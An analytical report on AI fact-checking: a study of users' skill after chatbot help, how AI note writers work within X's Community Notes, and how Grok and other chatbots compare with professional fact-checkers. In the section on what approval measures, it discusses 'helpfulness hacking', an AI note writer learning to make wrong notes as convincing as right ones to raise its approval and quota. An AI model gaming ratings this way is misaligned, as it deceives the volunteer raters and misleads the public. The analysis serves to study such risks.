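In each session, participants first judged four news items alone, two real and two fake, each with a headline and a picture. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help. The tests at the start and end of a session both measured unaided skill, the first two weeks after participants had last used the AI and the second immediately after they used it.

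| Measure | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the AI, compared with before it in the same session | +21.3 points |
| Unaided, just after using the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Unaided, before using the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points, not significant |

The AI helped people while they had it. They changed their first answer in 81% of conversations where it was wrong and kept it in 99% of those where it was right. Together with the 21.3-point gain, these rates imply that accuracy rose from roughly 73% to 94%.

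None of this improvement carried over to new items. In the test given just after people used the AI, performance got worse from session to session. People recognised fewer of the fakes, while their accuracy on real items hardly changed. Since half the items were fake, a 15.3-point fall in accuracy amounts to a fall of about 31 points in discernment.

It is less clear that the AI caused the decline, because no control group did the same tasks without it. Participants may have put less effort into the third session than the first, especially at the end of 40 minutes of rating and chatting. Rani and colleagues mention mental fatigue as a possible cause alongside dependence on the AI. Tired people who stop looking for signs of fakery might accept everything, which would also produce errors mainly on fakes.

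The items could also have caused the fall. The study used only 49, spread over its phases, and each participant judged just four new ones at the end of each session. The analysis accounted for differences between participants, but the paper reports no adjustment for how difficult the items were. A few unusually convincing fakes in the last session could explain much of the fall. A study could largely solve both problems by showing everyone the same items in different orders and having some people work without AI throughout.

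The sample is also small and selective. The researchers recruited 105 people, but 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. If people left because they found the sessions tedious, those who stayed may have been more diligent than average, which would make the decline more surprising. But people who learned quickly may also have left.

The test at the start of each session is the better guide to lasting skill. The 6.8-point fall on that test isn't statistically significant, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, which is consistent with a serious loss or, at most, a small gain. Assuming the two tests are independent, their declines differ by about 8.5 points, with a margin of roughly 12 points either way, so the figures don't establish a real difference between them. It is plausible but unproven that people recovered between sessions.

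Before the study, the researchers tested their AI fact-checker on 55 items and discarded the six (11%) it misjudged. To participants, the fact-checker therefore seemed to make no mistakes, so the study can't show whether a month of use makes people better or worse at catching an AI's errors.

Removing the six items also makes the 21-point gain look larger than it would be in practice. With those items included, the gain would have been about 13 points if people had followed the AI's wrong answers as readily as its right ones. People might have resisted some of the wrong answers, so the true figure could be between 13 and 21 points.

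Finally, the fakes came from a collection of AI-generated pictures and captions, so spotting them depended partly on noticing flaws in images. A person could get worse at spotting such fakes without getting worse at judging a politician's claim about unemployment.

Participants' impressions of what they had learned were unreliable. The researchers classed 27% of them as "progressive learners", who began sceptical and came to feel that the AI was teaching them, but the group as a whole showed no improvement. These classes are rough, since the paper quotes the same remarks from one participant as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

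Asking people guiding questions might work better. People did somewhat better on fakes afterwards if the AI had asked them such questions, though the questions were also associated with slightly worse performance during the conversation. The researchers tested many such correlations and this one was barely significant, so it is more an idea for a future experiment than a finding. It makes sense that a chatbot designed to persuade people would give them the right answer but little practice in finding one.

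### Learning who was right

*Learning to Trust* (2026), which studies how people interpret an AI's stated confidence, describes learning to calibrate trust through use as demanding. People have to keep track of the AI's errors over many interactions, work out how often it is right at each level of confidence, and then adjust how much they rely on it. To do this, they need to know which answers were wrong.

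People who use a chatbot to check facts rarely find out in time whether it was right. They ask about things they don't already know, so they struggle to notice its mistakes. Jones and colleagues point out that the truth about many questions emerges late or never. A rumour about a shooting may take weeks to settle, and by then most people who asked the chatbot about it have forgotten its answer. Even then, the correction comes from a newspaper or an official that some of them distrust. In the experiments, by contrast, participants saw the right answer immediately and had no reason to dispute it.

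Users have a harder time learning when to distrust an accurate system, because there are fewer errors to learn from. An AI that is right 93.5% of the time, as GPT-5.6 Luna was on plain questions, makes one mistake in about 15 answers. If a user eventually learns the truth about one claim in ten, she will discover one mistake in about 150 questions. She might learn from it that the system isn't perfect, but she won't learn that it is weak on breaking news and strong on history.

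The mistakes users notice are also unlikely to be typical. When ChatGPT denied that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, anyone who followed the news could see the error within hours. If a chatbot endorses an obscure false rumour, users may never find out. Someone who believes a wrong verdict also has less reason to keep checking than someone who doubts it. Users could therefore conclude that AI fact-checkers are too sceptical when they are too credulous, or the reverse.

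A fact-checking service could supply some of the missing feedback, for example by telling users when it has changed a verdict they received. Jones and colleagues tested only the two extremes of immediate, authoritative answers and no answers at all. A notice that arrives three weeks later, about one claim among dozens, is a much weaker signal. Dietvorst and colleagues' results also suggest that some people would stop using the service after receiving one.

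## AI-written notes in crowd fact-checking on X

On Community Notes, volunteers rate AI-written notes before the public sees them. A note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful, so many volunteers, rather than one, would have to approve a wrong note. How well this protects the public from the AI's mistakes depends on what the volunteers are judging when they rate a note.

### How Community Notes scores a note

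Contributors rate a proposed note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The system doesn't simply average these numbers. As Li and colleagues explain, it fits a model that predicts the rating r that user u gives note n:

r(u,n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i(u), the rater's intercept, is how generous this rater is compared with others.
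- f(u) × f(n) is the viewpoint term. It is positive when the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant and negative when they clash.
- i(n), the note's intercept, is the approval that the other terms can't explain. This is the note's helpfulness score.

The Community Notes algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in past ratings, without asking anyone about politics. In practice, negative estimates correspond to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters. A note counts as helpful if its score is above 0.4 (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*).

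Suppose μ + i(u) is 0.4 for every rater, and each rater is either left-leaning (f = −1) or right-leaning (f = 1). Two notes each receive 90 "helpful" ratings and 10 "not helpful" ratings.

| | "Helpful" from the left | "Helpful" from the right | Note's slant, f(n) | Score, i(n) | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | −0.5 | 0.1 | No |
| Note B | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

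Both notes have 90% approval, but the viewpoint term accounts for most of Note A's approval. In this simplified case, the score is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.4, so a large majority on one side can't make up for rejection by the other.

The real algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, which affects notes with few ratings most. If the effect were the same as adding five ratings at the usual approval of 0.4, a note as popular as Note B would score 0.33 after 10 ratings, which is too low, and 0.45 after 50, which is high enough.

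Most notes never get a decision. Of those written since the start of 2024, 87.1% still need more ratings and 9.4% are rated helpful. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for a note to be rated helpful. The rest have at least ten, but their raters don't agree enough.

### What notes written by people achieve

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues, in which medical professionals judged 205 notes about COVID-19 and found 97% of them accurate. Vaccines are well documented, so the figure could be lower for notes about breaking news or politics.

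Notes also slow the spread of posts. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025), cited by Miller and colleagues, found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. But *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If a note prevents 46% of the remaining 20%, that is only about 9% of the total. Publishing notes faster could therefore do much more good than writing them better.

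Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues (2024) found that people trusted fact-checks more when a note explained what was wrong with the particular post than when they saw a generic misinformation flag. There is less evidence on whether notes change beliefs. Twitter's own survey, which Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite, found that helpful notes made users about 26% less likely to agree with the post. That is similar to the effect of fact-checkers' labels in Martel and Rand's experiments, but the survey covered only posts whose notes had already won broad approval.

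The main weakness is coverage. *Needs More Ratings* cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show any. Raters also tend to skip claims that take more effort to research and refute. Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) thought community notes could cover more posts than they could themselves, but complained of uneven quality, possible bias and slow publication.

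### How AI writers get their notes onto X

X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025 to get more notes sooner. Much of this section comes from the company's own account, by Miller and colleagues, but outsiders can check a good deal of it because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code of its Community Writer.

Anyone can build an AI writer, but it must pass three automatic tests on its 50 most recent notes before volunteers see its work. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must not look like harassment or abuse. A model trained on past ratings estimates whether each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion, and enough of the notes must score well. None of the tests checks whether the notes are true. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started the process, 32 had published a note and 19 were still active.

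After that, a writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − notes rated not helpful) / all its recent notes.

The calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may publish up to 50 notes a day, and one with 20% up to 500. X supplies the posts in feeds of different sizes, based mainly on how many users have requested a note or asked Grok whether a post is true. The smallest feed averaged 428 posts a day in June 2026 and the largest 24,389. Writers need a good record to use the larger feeds, where posts arrive sooner but a smaller share of them need a note.

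The Community Writer, X's own system, works in several steps:

1. A filter predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note.
2. Two versions of Grok research the post and either draft notes or decline. X has trained one of them on what raters found helpful in the past.
3. Further models reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval or that resemble recent failures. One of them compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages.
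4. Once a note is up for rating, the system checks its ratings every minute. It can delete a note after only three ratings if failure looks likely.

Over four weeks in June 2026, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The filter kept 116,649 of them, the writers drafted notes for 76,787, and the system submitted notes on 8,981. About one in 720 posts in the feed (946 in total) received a helpful note from the system.

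Across all feeds, the Community Writer wrote 41% of the notes proposed on X and 52% of the helpful ones, but its notes received only 22% of volunteers' ratings. This saves volunteers' time, as Miller and colleagues point out, but it also means that fewer people examined each note.

The journalist Alex Mahadevan runs a bot that covers only US politics and publishes each of its decisions. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan explains that the bot looks for fact-checks, government data and other evidence, and drafts a note only if the evidence directly addresses the post's claim. A separate check rejects any note containing a web address that the model wrote itself, because an earlier version invented some. The bot declines most posts, and Mahadevan expects it to have a low helpfulness rating because it is hard to get people to agree about political misinformation. X's quota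 would reward choosing a subject on which people agree more easily.

### Ratings of AI and human notes on the same posts

In the most careful comparison, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and, if so, to write it. It wrote no note for about 36% of posts, mostly because they didn't seem misleading.

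It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and the researchers compared them with 1,332 notes people had written on the same posts. In total, 42,521 volunteers gave 108,169 ratings. They were ordinary contributors with no reason to please the researchers, and X told them which notes an AI had written.

The AI notes got better ratings on average. In Li and Bakker's model, which adjusts for how generous each rater is and for differences between notes, the advantage was 9.8 points out of 100 among politically neutral raters and 9.5 among left-leaning ones. The AI notes did better across the political spectrum, as Li and Bakker report, but the advantage among right-leaning raters was only 1.2 points.

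A second version of the model treats viewpoint as a continuous scale. It estimates the AI's advantage, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a rater with viewpoint f as

0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f².

By this formula, the advantage disappears at about f = 0.55, and raters further to the right prefer human notes. The same happens on the left, but only beyond f = −1.0. Both points depend on the shape of curve the researchers chose. One possible reason for the difference is that right-leaning raters may trust large news organisations less, and the AI cited these more often, though the study didn't test this explanation. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and the BBC in 4.2%, compared with 1.6% and 1.1% for people, who most often cited posts on X.

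The advantage looks smaller when the same person rated both kinds of note on the same post. Raters gave both notes the same rating in 71.0% of these comparisons, rated the AI note higher in 15.8%, and rated the human note higher in 13.2%. Many raters may be judging whether the post needs a note at all, in which case the wording of a particular note would make little difference to their ratings.

Raters can also tick reasons for their ratings. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58.2% vs. 51.2%). When they were not fully satisfied, they called AI notes argumentative or biased less often (15.4% vs. 22.3%), but unnecessary more often (36.6% vs. 25.7%). They marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often (24.0% vs. 22.6%). Raters thus judged the AI notes better in sourcing and tone, but no more accurate.

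The AI's advantage was largest on posts about conspiracy theories and health, where good sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which are often hard to check without tools that this AI writer lacked. Other AI writers may have different strengths.

### Why the success rates disagree

Despite their better ratings, the AI notes in Li and Bakker's study reached "helpful" status less often than the human ones. Other studies found the opposite. The largest, *AI Writers on Community Notes*, covers 423,915 notes and comes from the R Street Institute, a US think tank that opposes most regulation of content moderation. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later period.

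| Study | Notes compared | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | One AI writer and people on the same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| R Street Institute | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All notes from early 2026 to 5 May | 14.1% | 9.0% |

Timing explains much of the first result. AI writers receive a post only after enough users have flagged it, while people can write a note as soon as they see the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI's. The human notes had more time to collect ratings, with a median of 51 compared with 22 for the AI notes. The algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

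To remove this handicap, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. They also earned helpful status slightly more often (2.4% against 1.9%), but that difference could be due to chance. Both rates are very low because the recalculation discards most of the ratings.

R Street's figures have a different problem because AI writers and people don't write about the same posts. People can write about any post, including those hardly anyone sees, while AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, people's success rate was 18.0%, twice the rate R Street found for human notes in general. This suggests that the choice of posts accounts for much of the gap R Street found.

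Unlike AI writers, people can also write notes arguing that a post is not misleading, though X doesn't display them. These made up 17.6% of human notes in R Street's data. Even if none counted as helpful, leaving them out would raise the human success rate only to about 10.9%, so they explain little of the difference between human and AI success rates.

R Street Institute also looked only at notes that had received a verdict, and found that 88.8% of the AI notes were rated helpful, compared with 68.5% of the human ones. It treats this as a better measure of quality. But an AI writer that deletes its failing notes early, as the Community Writer now does, would score higher on this measure without writing better notes. R Street also projects that nearly 6,200 more AI notes would be rated helpful if enough people rated them, but this assumes that the notes raters ignored are as good as the ones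 they judged.

Collaborative notes, which X introduced in February 2026, had the lowest success rate of all. Grok drafts these notes and then revises them in response to volunteers' suggestions. De and colleagues found that the revisions improved the notes' scores, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes became helpful notes. Each revision counts as a new note, and only 40.9% of the people who rated the first version also rated the second. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions.

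Of the volunteers' suggestions, 4.8% expressed resistance to using AI. Still, 76.5% of the posts with collaborative notes had no other proposed note, so the method may reach posts that other writers neglect.

### What approval measures

A note is rated helpful only when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. This should favour the truth, because when a false note helps one political side, people on the other side have a motive to look for the error. But neither side has much reason to check a note that gives the wrong date for a photograph of a flood. The system should therefore be better at stopping partisan errors than neutral ones, such as wrong dates that an AI gives for pictures.

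Irons and colleagues' experiment gives another reason for doubt, since people who read an LLM's explanation missed most of the planted errors. Volunteers who read an AI's note are in a similar position unless they open its links. AI notes may also seem more authoritative because they have more links, an average of 2.2 compared with 1.4 for human notes, according to R Street. Their sources may well be better, but the number of links doesn't show whether the pages support the note.

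The risk grows when developers train AI writers on the ratings. Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but aren't accurate. Approval rates might not reveal the problem. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 notes, 100 of them wrong, and raters approve 15% of the right ones.

| Approval of wrong notes | Right notes shown | Wrong notes shown | Success rate | Share of shown notes that are wrong |
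|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 135 | 5 | 14.0% | 3.6% |
| 15% | 135 | 15 | 15.0% | 10.0% |

If the AI learns to make its wrong notes as convincing as its right ones, its success rate rises, its quota may rise too, and the share of wrong notes among those the public sees nearly triples. Nothing suggests that this has happened on X, but the published success rates aren't enough to rule it out. Medical professionals checked human notes for Allen and colleagues' study. None of the studies of AI notes described here included a comparable check by experts or measured what readers believed after seeing an AI note.

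A writer can also win approval by avoiding difficult subjects. X's largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which a person wrote a helpful note, but the Community Writer's filter reduced that share to 55.8% by removing posts that seemed unlikely to get one. Li and colleagues also worried that AI notes would converge on a bland, inoffensive style.

R Street's figures are somewhat reassuring, because they show that AI writers evidently still cover politics. Of the AI notes on political topics, 15.8% reached "helpful" status, against 5.7% of human ones. Part of that gap must reflect which political posts the AI writers chose.

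### Mistaken notes and whether raters caught them

In October 2025 the US news channel MSNBC posted a video of a large crowd in Boston at one of the "No Kings" protests. An AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note dating the video to 2017. The note was wrong and was never approved, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). But contributors can see proposed notes, and screenshots of this one spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on it, and other users accused MSNBC of manipulation. Grok also repeated the date to users and cited the proposed note as support, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*.

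Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* credited the bot with 174 helpful notes out of 1,143, more than any human contributor in its ranking. The bot later posted a note acknowledging the mistake, with a screenshot of its earlier note.

Other errors resembled those of chatbots that don't search for recent information. One AI note said an incident in September 2025 took place after Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021. Another called Trump a private citizen during his second term. CJR reports that volunteers voted against publishing either note.

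In these cases the system kept false notes from appearing under posts, but that is weaker evidence of raters' good judgement than it seems. Most notes, right or wrong, never appear, so a wrong note may stay hidden only because few people rated it. Wrong notes that never appeared are also easier to find than wrong notes that raters approved, because an approved one would look like any other helpful note until someone checked it.

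A more common fault is correcting a claim that nobody made. "Note not needed" was the most frequent complaint in R Street's data. It appeared in 50.6% of the "not helpful" ratings for AI notes and 42.4% of those for human notes. One AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Another correctly said that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there.

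Raters seem to catch many unnecessary AI notes, but this takes time away from notes that need careful checking. In seven months, they marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times, which R Street estimates took about 6,900 hours.

### Whether AI writers replace volunteers

The safeguard needs people to keep taking part. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI writers wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X, according to Indicator, a news site that follows the program. Indicator describes the shift as power passing from a community to a few hobbyists and researchers. Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes at X, replied that people clearly value the AI notes.

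A rising AI share doesn't prove that AI writers are displacing people, because the share would also rise if people wrote as much as before and AI writers added more. R Street found this pattern up to March 2026, with people proposing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month and no clear decline. However, AI writers produced only 13.9% of helpful notes over that period, and the data end before their share reached half.

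Miller and colleagues also argue that AI notes add to human-written ones rather than replace them. By September 2026, the number of helpful notes a day was 86.0% higher than before AI writers arrived. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had only AI notes, which they take as a sign that people saw no need to propose an alternative. But some people might have written a note if the AI hadn't written one first, so the 42% figure doesn't show whether AI writers reach neglected posts or get to popular ones sooner.

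X's own numbers suggest that people produced fewer helpful notes, but that AI writers added far more than were lost. If AI writers produced at least 52% of helpful notes, people produced at most 48% of a total that was 1.86 times its earlier level. That is at most 0.89 times the old total, so helpful notes by people fell by at least 11%. This estimate is rough because it combines the June share with the September total.

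The fall may have other causes, since the share of new writers who kept writing notes was shrinking before any AI writer joined. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk* reports that 67% of people who wrote their first note in January 2024 wrote another within four months, compared with 54% of those who started in February 2025.

Volunteers may leave if AI notes mean that fewer of their own get published. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, one of whom also writes for Indicator, tested part of this idea by comparing newcomers whose first note scored just above the 0.4 threshold for publication with those whose first note fell just short, assuming that luck largely separates the two groups. They estimate that publication raised the chance of writing a second note by 9.6 percentage points, from a base of about 69%. But the 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise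 of 23.5, so the true effect could be large or nil.

The research most often cited as evidence of displacement is about Grok as a chatbot that answers users' questions, not about AI note writers. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou (2026) studied the chatbot's arrival on X, months before AI writers could propose notes. They projected participation in Community Notes from the three months before the launch and compared the projection with actual participation in the three months after it. Requests for notes, active contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection.

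The trend might have changed anyway. Community Notes had an outage in May 2025, apparently within the study period, when the number of contributors dropped to 57% of its usual level. Renault and colleagues found a similar decline in proposed notes after Grok's launch and suggested that people may use LLMs instead of Community Notes, but they said their data couldn't show cause and effect.

*Asking Grok* (2026) found that only 11.2% of the posts users had asked Grok about also received a request for a note. Perhaps Grok and notes serve different needs, or perhaps people who have an answer from Grok don't bother to request a note.

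X could run an experiment to settle whether AI notes replace notes that people would otherwise write. It could withhold AI notes from a random selection of flagged posts for a few days and count how many helpful notes people wrote on them. If people wrote many more than usual, that would mean AI notes had been replacing some of theirs, and if they wrote no more than usual, that would mean AI notes had only been adding to the total.

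Even then, the count would leave out the volunteers who only rate. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues put the number of people who rate or write notes in a month at about 605,000, compared with about 40,000 who write them. The system could lose many of its human writers and still filter AI notes if enough raters with different views remained. But the same people often do both jobs. Of those who rated collaborative notes, 83.3% had already earned the right to write notes, so losing writers could also mean losing some of the most experienced raters.

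The number of volunteers matters, and so does their independence from AI. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of the notes written by people cited a page from Grok. If raters also ask Grok whether a Grok-written note is correct, they may repeat Grok's mistakes.

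## Chatbots that answer fact-check requests in public

X users can tag Grok under a post to ask whether it is true, and Grok replies publicly in the same thread. The AI company Perplexity has an account that works similarly. Unlike Community Notes, these answers appear without anyone checking them first. The requests are a public record of what people doubt, and the answers can be compared with professional fact-checkers' judgements.

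### How people ask, and how often

Grok began answering in X threads in March 2025. According to Wack and Warren, the September 2026 version of the study by Renault and colleagues counts 1,555,275 English-language fact-check requests to Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025. Earlier drafts gave almost 1.4 million and then 1,671,841.

People seem to have kept asking for these fact-checks. Wack and Warren collected a random 10% of the requests containing phrases such as "is this true" or "fact check this" that Grok received in January and February 2026. Their sample had 47,899 requests, which implies a total of roughly 240,000 a month.

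Fact-checks are still a minority of the requests people make to these chatbots. They made up 7.6% of interactions with the two bots in the February 2026 draft by Renault and colleagues, and most concerned politics, economics and current events. *Asking Grok*, which sampled 169,137 exchanges in many languages between March and May 2025, puts verification at 17.8% and general requests for information at 36.6%. The studies used different samples and definitions, and it is often hard to tell whether someone is checking a claim or just asking about it.

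The requests are usually short. Indicator reports that "is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, with 447,083 posts. That wording leaves Grok to work out which claim in the post the person doubts.

In the February draft, users who asked Grok for fact checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. But both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to question posts by Republicans, so users weren't only challenging the other party. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, which matches earlier research that relied on professional fact-checkers and on crowds.

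### Who sees the answers

Most answers reach few people. In the sample for *Asking Grok*, the median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. A Community Note, by contrast, appears directly under the post. Even so, if fact-check replies are viewed as often as Grok's other replies, half of the 1.56 million had at least 44 views each. That would be at least 34 million views in total, including some from the people who asked.

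The answers come quickly. The median wait for Grok was 2.7 minutes in spring 2025, and Wack and Warren measured 59 seconds in early 2026. People typically asked for verification about six hours after the post appeared, while the first helpful note took a median of 21 hours. For 85.7% of the posts that got a helpful note, someone had asked Grok before the note was visible.

*Asking Grok* also reports that 76.8% of users in the sample tagged Grok only once, and describes adoption as widespread but shallow. The figure probably overstates how many people tried Grok once and stopped. The sample covers nearly three months but is small relative to Grok's output, which was about 450,000 posts in four days of June 2025, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Someone who tagged Grok ten times could easily appear in the sample only once.

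### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

To estimate how often the bots are right, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers, who rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. In the September 2026 version of their paper, Grok-3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers matched each other (59.3%).

The second figure limits what the first can mean, because no bot can agree fully with people who disagree among themselves. Suppose each fact-checker picks the right rating with probability a, and that their mistakes are independent and split evenly between the two wrong ratings. Two fact-checkers then agree with probability

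a² + (1 − a)² / 2.

This equals 59.3% if a is about 75%. Even a bot that was always right would then match a fact-checker only 75% of the time. A bot that is right with probability q would match one with probability

qa + (1 − q)(1 − a) / 2,

which equals 57.9% if q is about 73%. On these assumptions, Grok-3 was nearly as accurate as one professional working alone, and both were wrong on about a quarter of the posts.

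The assumptions lean toward overstating everyone's accuracy. Fact-checkers who read the same articles may make the same mistakes, which would make them less accurate than their agreement suggests. Some disagreements may also be about whether thin evidence makes a claim false or merely uncertain, and in those cases neither rating is clearly a mistake. With 188 posts, the margin of error is several points either way, so the 1.4-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

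The results in the February draft were less favourable. On 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through xAI's developer interface did better than the bot on X. *Asking Grok* and other work still cite the 54.5% figure, usually without the 64.0% for comparison, which makes Grok look much worse than it was.

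### Agreement with Perplexity and Community Notes

Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both checked, according to the February draft. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other false. At least one must have been wrong each time, so their average rate of wrong verdicts was at least 6.8%. In the remaining 33.8%, one bot gave a definite verdict and the other didn't.

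Wack and Warren found more agreement when they asked a Perplexity model to check a sample of Grok's verdicts from early 2026. Among the posts the Perplexity model could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. The earlier figures from the February draft are closer to these if the cases in which one bot was uncertain are left out. Grok and Perplexity then agreed on at most 79% of posts.

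Two chatbots can agree and both be wrong. In June 2025, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, found that the Grok and Perplexity accounts on X had both confirmed a false claim that China had sent cargo planes with military aid to Iran. When NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about the claim, six repeated it. Disagreement between chatbots is a more useful signal, and it is common. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the fact-checking company Lenz, five leading models did not all agree on 63% of 1,000 claims from users.

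Community Notes offer another check on the bots, at least for the falsehoods they miss, because the notes that X displays only dispute posts. In their first draft, from December 2025, Renault and colleagues found that the bots rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that notes called misleading, as Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* Wack and Warren's figures imply a similar rate for early 2026. Of the posts with a displayed note and a clear verdict from Grok, Grok had judged about 19% true.

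Not all of these are real contradictions. Wack and Warren used Claude to classify the notes on those posts. It classified 57.3% of them as saying the central claim was false, and another 37.4% as objecting to the framing, adding context, correcting a detail or saying that the facts had since changed. Nobody checked this classification by hand, but if it is roughly right, Grok and the notes flatly contradicted each other on about one in nine of the posts. Only 5.7% of the posts with a displayed note showed it before the first request, so the note was rarely available to Grok in advance.

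### Claims that someone has already checked

Fact-checking is easiest for an AI when a reliable source has already published the answer. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this using models mostly from 2024 and early 2025 and the PolitiFact claims mentioned earlier, which date from 2007 to 2024.

The researchers scored the models with a measure called macro F1. For each of PolitiFact's six ratings, let P be the share of the model's uses of it that match PolitiFact's, and R the share of PolitiFact's uses of it that the model reproduces. Then

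F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and macro F1 is the average across the six ratings. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing among six equally common ratings scores about 0.17.

Without web search, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3, and the weakest did no better than guessing. Models designed to reason at length scored 0.06 higher on average. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, and the model linked to PolitiFact's own article in 46% of its answers. Google's Gemini 2.0 models scored lower with search than without it and hardly ever cited a page.

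When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose to 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the models mainly had to find the right summary and copy the rating. This is a good way to spread existing fact checks, but the score is weak evidence of how well a model would judge a claim that nobody has checked.

More recent tests used newer chatbots and simpler questions. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran since December 2025 and asked six chatbots two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a Ukrainian monastery, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six chatbots pointed out the mistake.

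The table compares this test with two others from 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) and a study by Forum AI. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Test | Chatbots | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
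| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11, including ChatGPT-5.2, Grok and Gemini | Repeating a false claim | More than 28% |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |
| NPR, July 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude | Not clearly debunking a false story | About 25% |

The rates aren't directly comparable. Forum AI's standard is stricter in one way, because it counts factual errors even in answers that reach the right verdict. But NPR counted muddled answers as failures, including one in which Meta AI repeated a fake report attributed to the French magazine Le Point and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

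NPR also found that the chatbots left a false story completely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries that search engines show above their results did so more often. A 25% failure rate is therefore a poor reason to go back to ordinary searching. But neither the NPR test nor the NewsGuard test measures how often the chatbots wrongly flag true claims, because every story in them was false and a chatbot that rejected everything would have passed.

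### Same-day news

Newer systems do well on news only hours old. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 9 to 22 February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages, written each day about that day's BBC reports. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%.

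Those scores are close to a best case, because the BBC's reporting is easy to find online and the right answer was always among the five options. When the researchers removed the options for one day's questions in April, accuracy fell by 13 points for Grok 4 and by 11 to 22 points across the models. Accuracy was also lower in Hindi (79.3%, against 89% to 91% in the other languages), partly because the models often relied on English sources that gave different details. Hindi accounted for 6.3% of requests in the sample for *Asking Grok*.

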